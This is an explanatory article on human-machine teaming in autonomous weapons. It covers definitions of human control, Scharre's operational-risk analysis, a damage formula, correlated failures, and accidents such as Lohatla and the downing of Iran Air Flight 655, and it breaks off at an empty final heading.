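# Human-machine teaming in autonomous weapons: weighing legal and ethical risk against operational risk

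## Autonomous weapons, human control and two kinds of risk

An autonomous weapon system finds and attacks targets without further orders once someone switches it on. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, chiefly to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. Newer software can take over more of the work, and governments, lawyers and officers disagree about how much of it people should keep. One widely held position is that people and machines should each do the part they do better, an arrangement called human-machine teaming. Whether this makes the use of force safer, more lawful, or both depends a good deal on what "control" and "risk" mean.

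### The definition and the quarrel over it

Most discussions of autonomous weapons start from the US definition. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons in the US armed forces, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack, and engaging means using force against it. The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, as long as they can attack without further input. It applies regardless of how the software works or how sophisticated it is.

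Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the working group that drafted the first version of the directive in 2012, according to the think tank's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition in the debate to that text, but *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that states had not agreed on an international definition. The 2023 text has "operator" where the 2012 text had "human operator", but a machine still cannot fill the role because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

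One complaint about the definition is that it covers many old systems. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls autonomy in lethal systems a half-century-old reality and cites Aegis and Patriot, which the United States uses to defend ships and ground sites against air attack. Those systems run on fixed if-then rules, and engineers can trace afterwards why a given input produced a given output. Some people would therefore reserve the word "autonomous" for machines that learn or adapt. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, found no clear boundary between "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous", and pointed out that a very simple device can run unsupervised. A definition based on function avoids the argument over how intelligent a machine must be to count as autonomous, but it groups an old missile-defence system with a drone that learns from data.

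A second difficulty is the meaning of "select". The Department of Defense treats a weapon as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has chosen. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a model of aircraft does not. So the HARM, an American missile that homes in on a radar its crew has already chosen, is semi-autonomous. The Harpy, which can circle for more than two and a half hours searching a wide area for any enemy radar, is autonomous. The HARM's classification depends partly on tactics, because the crew has to fire it so that the chosen radar is probably the only one the missile can detect.

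Newer equipment is no easier to classify. *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a July 2026 JURIST commentary by the lawyer Elliot Winter, cites the Bullfrog as a fielded autonomous weapon. The US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog that month. Winter describes a system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Automatic aiming alone would not make the system autonomous. Under the directive, a weapon can track and identify targets and even time its shots automatically and still be semi-autonomous, provided an operator decides which targets to attack.

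In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz complains that nobody knows what people mean by "fully autonomous weapons". Even Scharre's usage is inconsistent. In a 2016 report, he wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", but he also classed the Harpy as fully autonomous and counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire under supervision alone.

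The official wording may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and then a review every year. CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, including the software that links the steps. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update. The CSIS proposal would make the biggest practical difference, because under the current directive, software that proposes targets to a human crew is not an autonomous weapon.

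### Where the person stands

Suppose an air-defence battery guards an airfield. It has a radar, a computer, a launcher with eight missiles, and an operator at a screen. This example follows the same steps as any engagement, meaning the use of force against one target, from its selection to the strike.

First, the battery's radar detects an object 40 kilometres away and closing fast. To identify it, the computer compares its speed, height and path with stored patterns and sends out a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. No answer comes, and the computer labels the object a hostile missile. The decision to attack or hold fire comes next, followed by the launch. In the final stage, assessment, the radar shows whether the object is still flying, and a person or program decides whether to fire again, move on to another target or treat the first label as a mistake.

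With a *human in the loop*, the sequence stops after identification. The screen shows the object, its label and a proposal to fire, and the launcher does not fire until the operator presses a button. If she is too doubtful, distracted or injured to press it, the missile stays in the launcher. She also sees the result of one shot before she approves the next.

With a *human on the loop*, the computer labels the target and proceeds to launch without waiting for approval. The operator sees the same screen and has, say, eight seconds to cancel. If she does nothing, the missile launches.

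With a *human out of the loop*, the battery repeats all five steps and nobody can intervene in time, perhaps because the crew has left or the cable to the launcher is broken. The crew learns later what the battery attacked. If the computer has begun to mislabel friendly aircraft, the battery can keep firing until all eight missiles are gone. This is why Scharre pays so much attention to damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it or it runs out of ammunition.

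So the operator's inaction has opposite effects in the first two arrangements. In both, however, the computer does the detecting and identifying, and an operator who approves each shot still relies on what it shows her. In his account of the person in the loop, Scharre assumes that she has enough information to make an informed decision and isn't approving shots as a formality. Much of the argument about human approval depends on this large assumption.

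Under the US definition, a battery that needs approval for each engagement is semi-autonomous, while one that fires under supervision is already an autonomous weapon. Supervision also requires more than the phrase "on the loop" suggests, because the Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. If thirty missiles arrive at once and the eight seconds shrink to one, the operator is still at her screen but is effectively out of the loop.

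Human supervision of a system can change while the hardware stays the same. Scharre's example is a thermostat, which works unsupervised while its owner is out and under supervision when the owner checks and adjusts it by phone. Many air-defence systems likewise have several modes, and a crew can switch between them as an attack develops.

Officials do not always use the loop terms in this way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, quotes revised US targeting doctrine that describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". In Scharre's sense, the person in the loop need not initiate anything, only approve or refuse what the machine has prepared. The imaginary battery's computer initiates every engagement, yet its operator is still in the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that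 a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but this statement does not make clear which step the human controls.

Diplomats have tried wording that avoids the term "loop". JURIST reports that in April 2026 the chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons wrote of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase leaves much room for disagreement about human intervention, with proposals ranging from a power to cancel or suspend an attack to direct human control at all times. "Meaningful human control", the best-known phrase of this kind, is contested for similar reasons.

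### Two risks, and who causes them

*Legal and ethical risk* is the chance of unlawful or wrongful harm, or of harm for which nobody is held accountable. *Operational risk* is the chance that a military loses its own forces, fails in its mission or loses control of a crisis through error, delay or malfunction.

Both kinds of risk can arise even when all the equipment works properly. An attack can be unlawful even if the weapon hits exactly what its commander wanted, and a battery can lose the airfield because its operator took ten seconds too long. Scharre describes a further case, in which an autonomous drone patrolling during a tense stand-off attacks an enemy target that would be legitimate in war, when nobody meant to start one. The result could be disastrous even if the choice of target was defensible.

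The clause about harm for which nobody answers is the most disputed part of the first definition. Many critics hold that autonomy itself creates a gap in responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, instead attributes any gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. It warns that leaders may use confidence scores and procedures as moral cover for violence they ordered. The legal scholar Marta Bo also rejects the idea that mistakes in war, with or without AI, must always leave such gaps. If these arguments are right, a military can reduce this part of the risk by changing who signs off on which decisions, without changing the weapon.

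Machines and people can each create both legal and ethical risk and operational risk, although a common shorthand attributes legal and ethical risk only to machines and operational risk only to people.

| | Legal and ethical risk | Operational risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine failure** | A radar-hunting weapon mistakes a civilian object for an enemy radar and destroys it (hypothetical). | A Patriot battery misidentifies an allied Tornado jet as a missile and shoots it down (2003). |
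| **Human error** | A US aircrew attacks a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, having taken it for another building (2015). | An F-16 pilot fires on a friendly Patriot radar that has locked on to his aircraft (2003). |

The shorthand leaves out the Tornado and the Kunduz hospital. According to Scharre, the Patriot mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, and the electronic check that should have identified the jet as friendly also failed. In Kunduz, people picked the wrong building, and the US military later punished 16 of its members. The column a case falls in depends on who was harmed. If the radar-hunting weapon made the same mistake about a radar on its own side, the harm would move from the left column of the table to the right.

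The rows do not separate human from machine error as cleanly as they appear to. People were in the loop when the Patriot shot down the Tornado, and Scharre blames the Patriot shoot-downs of that war partly on "unwarranted trust" in automation. The F-16 pilot who destroyed the radar a day later, killing no one, made a mistake, but a friendly battery had locked on to him first. The aircraft over Kunduz had lost its only datalink. The Department of Defense does not separate these causes either, and its definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty human-machine interaction along with malfunctions, software errors, jamming and decoys. A tally of accidents caused by "people" and by "machines" would therefore be of little help in choosing an arrangement. It is more useful to know at which step the mistake occurred and whether anyone was in a position to catch it.

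### The teaming thesis

Scharre made the best-known military argument for combining people and machines. In November 2015 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, made human-machine collaboration a centrepiece of the "third offset", a Pentagon strategy for gaining an advantage through new technology. Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, explained the idea using centaur chess, in which a person and a program play together on one side. The term "centaur warfighting" comes from the centaur of Greek myth, which is part human and part horse. Scharre made the case at length in the February 2016 report on operational risk and in a 2016 article, "Centaur Warfighting: The False Choice of Humans vs. Automation", in the *Temple International & Comparative Law Journal*.

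Scharre argues that automated systems are brittle. They are fast, precise and reliable in the conditions their designers foresaw, but outside those conditions they keep following their programming and can fail badly. People are slower and make many mistakes, but they can notice that a situation has changed. Testing reduces failures in complex systems but does not eliminate them, so some will happen over a long enough period. Scharre concludes that militaries should automate the tasks that machines perform better and keep a person to judge whether force is appropriate and to stop the weapon when it goes wrong. He prefers teaming "whenever possible", but accepts that an attack may come too fast for human approval and that an enemy may cut the link to the operator.

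Teaming here means more than a person approving each shot. In War on the Rocks in March 2015, Scharre expected people to stay in command "at the mission level rather than manually performing every task". Much military writing has followed him, and *Conscientious Centaurs* finds that most of the literature and most plans for future operations embrace human-machine teams. In *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) accept that people and machines will work in teams but dispute who will lead them. They suspect that in important areas of warfare an AI will direct several people, like a minotaur, which has an animal's head on a human body. Their objection matters here because the word "team" doesn't specify who gives the orders.

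In the 2016 report, Scharre set aside legal, moral and accountability questions and considered only safety, comparing the risk of an autonomous weapon with that of a similar weapon with a human in the loop. He wanted to know what makes human control effective, and left to others the question of what makes it "meaningful". He assumed that the weapon could do its basic job lawfully under most operating conditions.

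He counts civilian deaths, fratricide and accidental escalation among the possible results of an unintended engagement, which is an attack on people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. His "operational risk" is thus broader than the term as defined above, and includes some harm that belongs under legal and ethical risk. He does not address whether a given attack would be lawful, or who would answer for it if it were not.

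Scharre himself called the assumption of lawful use contestable. He thought it already held only in limited settings, such as undersea operations with no civilians present and attacks on military vehicles, with tight restrictions on where and for how long the weapon could operate. In a city, his comparison of accident risks might still favour the human in the loop, but a commander would first have to establish that the attack was lawful.

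## How much harm a failing weapon can do before it is stopped

Once a weapon starts attacking the wrong targets, the harm depends largely on how soon it stops. According to Scharre, the potential damage depends first on the hazard of a single wrong strike. A 2,000-pound bomb is more dangerous than a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks or radars. The potential damage also depends on how quickly the weapon engages targets, how long it takes someone to correct it, how much ammunition it carries and how large an area it can reach.

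Most of these fit into a simple formula, which is an illustration and not a way to predict casualties:

harm = h × min(M, r × T)

Here h is the harm from one wrong strike, r is the number of wrong strikes per minute, T is the number of minutes the failure lasts, and M is the number of shots the weapon carries. The formula uses the smaller of M and r × T because the weapon stops either when a person intervenes or when it runs out of ammunition. If N identical weapons share the flaw and meet the same conditions, the total harm is N times as large. Reach enters the formula through r, since a weapon can only hit the wrong objects it comes across.

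### The three forms of control in numbers

Suppose the computer in the imaginary air-defence battery begins to label friendly two-seat jets as hostile missiles. The battery has eight missiles (M = 8) and can fire four times a minute (r = 4), and every hit kills two people (h = 2).

If the operator must approve each shot, she may believe the first label and approve the launch. She then sees what she has hit and refuses the next proposal, so the failure lasts 15 seconds. Suppose that an operator who only supervises needs 45 seconds to realise what is happening and stop the battery. If nobody is watching, the failure could last an hour, which is long enough for 240 shots, but the battery has only eight missiles.

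| Form of control | T (minutes) | r × T | Wrong strikes | Deaths, one battery | Deaths, ten batteries with the same flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Human on the loop | 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 60 |
| Human out of the loop | 60 | 240 | 8 | 16 | 160 |

The times are invented, and the results are sensitive to them. If an operator approves whatever the computer proposes, the results in the first row move closer to those in the third. A supervised battery that fired 100 times a minute would be empty in five seconds, long before its operator acted. Crews who heard of the first accident by radio might hold their fire, in which case the figures of 20 and 60 in the last column would be too high.

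A machine that fails less often than people can still do more harm if each failure causes more wrong strikes. Suppose people attack the wrong target in 5 of every 1,000 engagements and the machine fails in 1. Each human mistake causes one wrong strike, because the person looks again before the next shot, while each machine failure causes eight before the machine is stopped. Over 1,000 engagements, people make 5 wrong strikes and the machine makes 8, or 1.6 times as many. The machine would do the same harm as people if each failure caused five wrong strikes, and 0.6 times as much if a supervisor stopped it after three.

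These figures are averages. If each of ten batteries fails equally often, they will shoot down the same number of friendly aircraft in the long run whether or not their failures are connected. But a shared flaw concentrates the losses, so ten unsupervised batteries could destroy 80 aircraft in one afternoon instead of over many years. Scharre observes that the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 did not change the course of the war, whereas many weapons attacking their own side at once might. A commander could reasonably accept a somewhat higher average loss to avoid losing so many aircraft at once.

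### Four weapons that attack radars

To isolate the effect of control, Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting software. The HARM missile and the Harpy are real, and the other two are hypothetical drones. He supposes that the software in each makes the same error, mistaking a friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar.

The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, and its seeker covers a small area. It can hit the wrong object only if that object is inside the area during the short time the seeker is active. The missile can hit only one object, and a crew that notices the mistake can decline to fire another.

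The Harpy also destroys itself along with a single target, so M is 1 for both weapons, and a single failure does about the same harm if the warheads are alike. However, the Harpy is much more likely to find a wrong object because it searches a wider area for far longer. Operators may also be unable to recall Harpies already in the air. If a unit launches twenty before it learns of the first mistake, it may have to wait until each of the other nineteen attacks something or runs out of fuel.

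Before launch, a HARM crew can consider whether the particular radar it is targeting stands in a town, while a Harpy crew can only judge the general risk of attacking radars in the area.

The first hypothetical drone would search as widely as the Harpy but need a human controller's approval before firing. On finding a radar, it would send her the target data, perhaps with an image of the radar and its surroundings. Scharre thinks a fairly low-bandwidth data link would be enough. If the software mislabels a civilian object as a radar, the controller has a chance to refuse the strike. If she makes the same mistake, one missile hits the wrong target and she can stop the rest. The drone's potential for damage is therefore roughly the same as the HARM's, despite its wider search.

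The second drone is the same aircraft without the approval step. It might stay up for 8 to 24 hours, range over thousands of miles and carry several missiles. If it carried six, one persistent error could cause six wrong strikes. Because it returns to base, a commander could also send it on patrol before any fighting begins. That would make no sense with a Harpy, because launching one already amounts to a decision to use force.

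Scharre concludes from this comparison that an autonomous weapon inherently has a higher damage potential than an equivalent weapon with an approval step. That is true, but a designer can change other features of the weapon too. A military that removed the approval step could load two missiles instead of six or confine the drone to a small area for an hour. Such limits reduce M, r or T, but they also make the drone less useful.

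### Why failures survive testing

One reason a tested weapon might mislabel its targets is that automated systems are brittle outside the conditions their designers foresaw. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2023, lists brittleness among the main obstacles to reliability. Software trained for a narrow task can falter when the task changes only slightly. Software can also fail under conditions its designers knew about. According to Scharre, all the onboard computers on eight American F-22 fighters shut down when the planes crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. Testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

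Systems that learn from data can misidentify unfamiliar inputs with high confidence, so a high confidence score is poor protection against such errors. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks were more than 99.6 percent confident that patterns that looked like static or wavy lines to people were animals and other objects. He thinks more capable systems only partly help, because they cope with more situations but make it harder for users to predict where they will fail.

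Even a small error rate produces many errors if a weapon has enough encounters. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. After 10,000 encounters, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 63 percent if the errors are independent. After a million, the expected number of wrong attacks is 100. A million encounters is realistic, since a US defence panel put the Patriot's possible observations of friendly aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq "in the millions".

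Testers would need about 30,000 encounters without an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 1 in 10,000, and those encounters would have to resemble the war in which the weapon is later used. Expert judgment is a weak substitute for such testing. Scharre recalls that before the Challenger disaster, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers.

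#### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these "normal accidents". They happen when a system is both complex, so that its parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene.

His standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but they needed a valve that someone had left closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it was closed. A second valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after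 two hours and twenty minutes.

The two hours and twenty minutes matter most for the formula, because T includes the time people need to work out what is wrong, and in a complex system that can be most of it. The plant's operators had full power to intervene, but some of their actions were mistaken because the instruments gave misleading readings. Scharre sees human approval as a way to loosen the coupling. The pause before each engagement keeps one error from leading to the next, much as stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast.

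Perrow's theory gives no way to tell whether to expect a failure next year or in a thousand years, and almost any possible failure becomes inevitable given enough time. Some organisations have also run dangerous systems with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then introduced a strict safety programme, SUBSAFE, and by 2003 had lost only one more submarine, which the programme had not certified. Scharre accepts this record but doubts that armed forces in many countries could match such standards for all their autonomous weapons. Perrow himself advised weighing a system's potential for catastrophe against the cost of the alternatives, and giving up some systems altogether.

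#### Deception

Enemies try to make weapons fail, a threat that nuclear plants and submarines on peacetime patrol rarely face. An enemy can break into the software, feed the sensors false data or exploit predictable behaviour. Suppose an enemy learns which signals a radar-hunting drone attacks and puts a cheap transmitter that imitates them next to a hospital. The drone destroys the hospital even though nothing in it has broken.

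Deception also makes the error rate from testing unreliable. A weapon may fail on only one input in 10,000 when inputs arrive by chance, but an enemy who discovers that input can present it every time. If the enemy has broken into the software, the intrusion may also disable the command that stops the weapon, raising both r and T.

Scharre thinks people are harder to subvert in this way, since soldiers who hear a radio order to attack their own side would probably ignore it. That order is easy to doubt, but people fall for decoys and false reports too, and a more believable order might well succeed.

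### The gun at Lohatla

A real accident shows how quickly a weapon can do harm and how hard it can be to establish the cause afterwards. On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The first reports resembled the bottom row of the table. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a computerised gun that swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells until it had emptied two 250-round magazines. ITWeb reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch.

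The official account was different. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, the defence minister said that eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets (Lekota, 2007). The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the line of guns. The crews had set the guns that day to manual mode, in which they aim the gun and then clamp the barrel in place. In the other mode, electric, a computer keeps the barrel's movement within limits.

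The length of the burst is uncertain. Lekota said in his published statement that it lasted less than a second, while *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) quotes him as telling parliament it lasted one eighth of a second. At that speed, one barrel would have had to fire at least 120 shots a second, far more than a cannon of this kind can. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports the minister's figures as eight shells in two seconds, which is more plausible.

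In January 2008 a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the board found a broken connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. Engelbrecht reports that the board and the police ruled out negligence and software as causes, but he also quotes Richard Young, a defence technology executive, who was sure there had been negligence. Young said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, physical barriers that keep the gun from turning outside its permitted arc. Both a broken connection and missing end-stops could have contributed, because a barrier that holds the gun can prevent harm even when a part breaks.

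The accident shows that a gun can fire too fast for supervision to be of any use. The burst hit 24 people and lasted about two seconds at most. Most of the ammunition was probably still unfired, since each magazine could hold 137 rounds. A faster operator would hardly have helped, but a physical stop might have. The accident is not evidence about faulty target recognition, because on the official account the gun did not select its targets.

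The board also found that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, so the army could have had ten such accidents. A pin had failed earlier on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not reported the failure to South Africa. After the accident, the army suspended firing of all its 35-millimetre anti-aircraft weapons until it knew the cause, according to a parliamentary reply published by the People's Assembly.

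### Whether people's mistakes are more varied

A common-mode failure occurs when one flaw or event makes many systems fail at the same time. The sheared pins could have caused one, and the eight F-22s at the date line experienced one. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators, which were supposed to cover for each other. Among autonomous weapons, the obvious common cause is software, because every copy contains the same errors.

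Scharre argues that people protect a military against this kind of failure because they differ from one another. One person's mistake can kill many, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make precisely the same mistake in the same way. His argument depends on how machines fail as well as how people do, and recent research is relevant to both.

The evidence supports him for copies of one machine, which often make the same mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six AI models that interpret images three times on the same path-tracing task. The answer to each image was a sequence of eight colours, so there were many ways to be wrong. Yet when two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 percent of cases. These models' answers vary somewhat from run to run, so weapons with fixed software and identical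 sensor data would presumably agree even more often.

A military could respond by using several different recognition programs. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested this with pictures from a driving simulator. It measured "coverage", roughly the share of objects that at least one detector handles correctly, with both missed objects and false alarms counted as errors. One detector alone had a coverage of 0.806. Adding a second model from the same family raised this to 0.855, while adding one with a different design instead raised it to 0.922. The related pair therefore shared errors on about 14.5 percent of objects, and the unrelated pair on about 7.8 percent. If two detectors each erred independently on 19.4 percent of objects, they would share errors on only about 3.8 percent, so using different designs helps but does not make the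 errors independent.

Buying software from different companies does not guarantee variety either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that language models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports earlier findings that inputs designed to deceive one model also deceive others to the extent that the models share a structure, and that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If the second finding also holds for target recognition, better software would fail less often, but different systems' failures would be more alike.

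Some evidence points the other way. *FailBench* (2026) compared 13 systems that judge from images whether a robot has completed its task. In an average pair, both systems failed on only 28 percent of the cases that at least one got wrong. Combining the three best systems raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.78, a smaller gain than the low overlap would suggest. None of these experiments involved a weapon, and the overlap in errors in a military system would depend on its sensors and training data.

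People working separately can also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than independent errors would explain, and a few difficult geometric calculations accounted for most of the shared failures. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. They found 429 cases in which two or more programs failed together, against about 115 expected by chance. Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases.

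Deciding whether to fire is different from writing a program, but the cause of the programmers' shared errors also applies to soldiers. The programmers worked from one specification and found the same parts of it hard, and soldiers likewise share manuals, instructors and rules of engagement. Scharre himself reports that an Army investigation criticised a whole community of Patriot operators for "trusting the system without question", so many people evidently made the same mistake.

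People and machines tend to make different mistakes, which matters for teaming. *LAION-C* (2025) compared the errors of people and vision models on distorted images. On a scale where 0 means that the errors coincide no more than chance and 1 means that they coincide completely, the values ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. This suggests that a person who looks at the picture could catch many of the machine's mistakes. The study cannot show whether people make the same mistakes as each other, because only one person judged each image. An operator who sees only the machine's label cannot check it against the picture, so if ten crews receive the same wrong label, differences between the crews may not prevent ten wrong attacks.

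## How people err in combat, and what waiting for them costs

Armed forces killed allies and bystanders by mistake long before any weapon could choose its own target. The case against relying on people alone rests on these mistakes and on the time people take to decide whether to fire, during which an enemy may escape or strike first.

### Four sources of human error

Under stress, people misread the evidence in front of them, often in ways that fit what they already expect. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the commander of a US Apache helicopter battalion led three helicopters in search of enemy vehicles while also serving as copilot and gunner in one of the aircraft. According to GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, he read the wrong grid coordinate from his navigation system. He had found two American armoured troop carriers, a Bradley and an M113, but the error placed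 them north of the American line, exactly where one report had put the enemy.

A tired or overburdened commander takes other people's word without checking it, even if he misreads nothing himself. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who favours autonomous weapons, lists time pressure, hunger and lack of sleep among the factors that bias human targeting decisions. He expects well-designed software to be free of all three.

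Communication can fail even when each person honestly reports what he sees. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a June 2014 strike by an American B-1B bomber that killed five US soldiers and one Afghan. The soldiers wore infrared strobes to mark themselves as friendly. The Washington Times (2014) reports that the pilot looked for the strobes through night-vision goggles, apparently unaware that he was too far away to see them. He truthfully told the ground controller that he saw no strobes, and the team took this to confirm that the troops were the enemy. In Nasiriyah, Iraq, in 2003, Marine units lost contact with one another and an air controller mistakenly cleared jets to attack an American position. As many as 10 Marines may have died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details 'Friendly Fire' Casualties in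 Deadly Battle*.

Deliberate wrongdoing differs from mistaking the target. The American soldiers who murdered hundreds of villagers at My Lai, Vietnam, in 1968 could see whom they were killing. Some cases lie between error and wrongdoing. In April 2002, two American F-16 pilots bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan, killing four and injuring eight. *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident* (Kozaryn, 2002) reports that the investigating board blamed poor flight discipline and a breach of the rules of engagement.

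### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the engagement from the crew's testimony and data tapes of the ship's Aegis combat system.

The crew of the Vincennes had some reason to expect a warplane. The ship had been firing on Iranian gunboats for four minutes when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late, on its regular flight to Dubai. Iranian fighters used the same airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of those aircraft, 125 were Iranian military planes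 and only two were airliners.

The ship's radar picked up the aircraft at 47 nautical miles and tracked it correctly throughout. The tapes show a steady climb to 13,500 feet, a speed of about 380 knots and a course inside a 20-mile-wide civil air corridor. The aircraft's transponder, which answers identification queries, sent only the type of code that civilian aircraft use, although military aircraft can send it too.

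The crew came to believe that an F-14 was diving at them. About three minutes after take-off, the sailor identifying aircraft saw a military reply code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. His equipment picked up replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand to follow a target. He had left it set on the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large display. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the label stayed on the display.

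In the final minute the crew's tactical information coordinator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing height, though his own screen should have shown it climbing. A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom the investigators consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. The inquiry also considered a simpler explanation, that he had confused the altitude with the range, which was falling. Rogers's chief air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he passed on the report without looking and later said he had no reason to doubt his people.

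The crew's memories were also unreliable. Several men recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet around the time of the attack. The investigators matched one of these recollections to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreck was falling.

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat, and for most of that time he was focused on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment across the control room. The internal voice circuits were so crowded that it was difficult to get a message through. The large screens he watched could not display altitude in real time. The airliner did not answer repeated warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies, probably because its pilots were too busy with the climb to monitor the civilian one.

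He had planned to attack at 20 nautical miles but held off because the ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft. Roughly a minute and a half later, he launched two missiles at about 10 miles. The delay did not help, because the only important new information he received was the false report that the aircraft was diving.

A nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged it no threat. Two of his crew recognised it as a regular flight that sailors associated with pilgrims to Mecca. They said they told an officer, but he did not remember hearing it. Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. Still, the difference between the two crews supports Scharre's view that people's mistakes vary more than those of identical machines. That difference did not help here because nobody passed the correct identification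 to the Vincennes.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about which error mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his ship's data system. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the false report of a dive may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this report alone was decisive. He thought an unidentified aircraft that approached the ship and ignored warnings would have counted as a possible attacker even without the F-14 label. If Crowe was right, a machine with perfect data and the same rules could also have shot down the airliner, since Aegis could measure a target's height and speed but not tell an Airbus from a fighter.

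Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but the defense secretary ordered its withdrawal, and the inquiry recommended no discipline for anyone. The United States later paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655, July 3, 1988*. People made every decision that day, yet the military held none of them responsible for the 290 deaths, so a gap in responsibility can evidently arise without autonomous weapons.

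### USS Gettysburg

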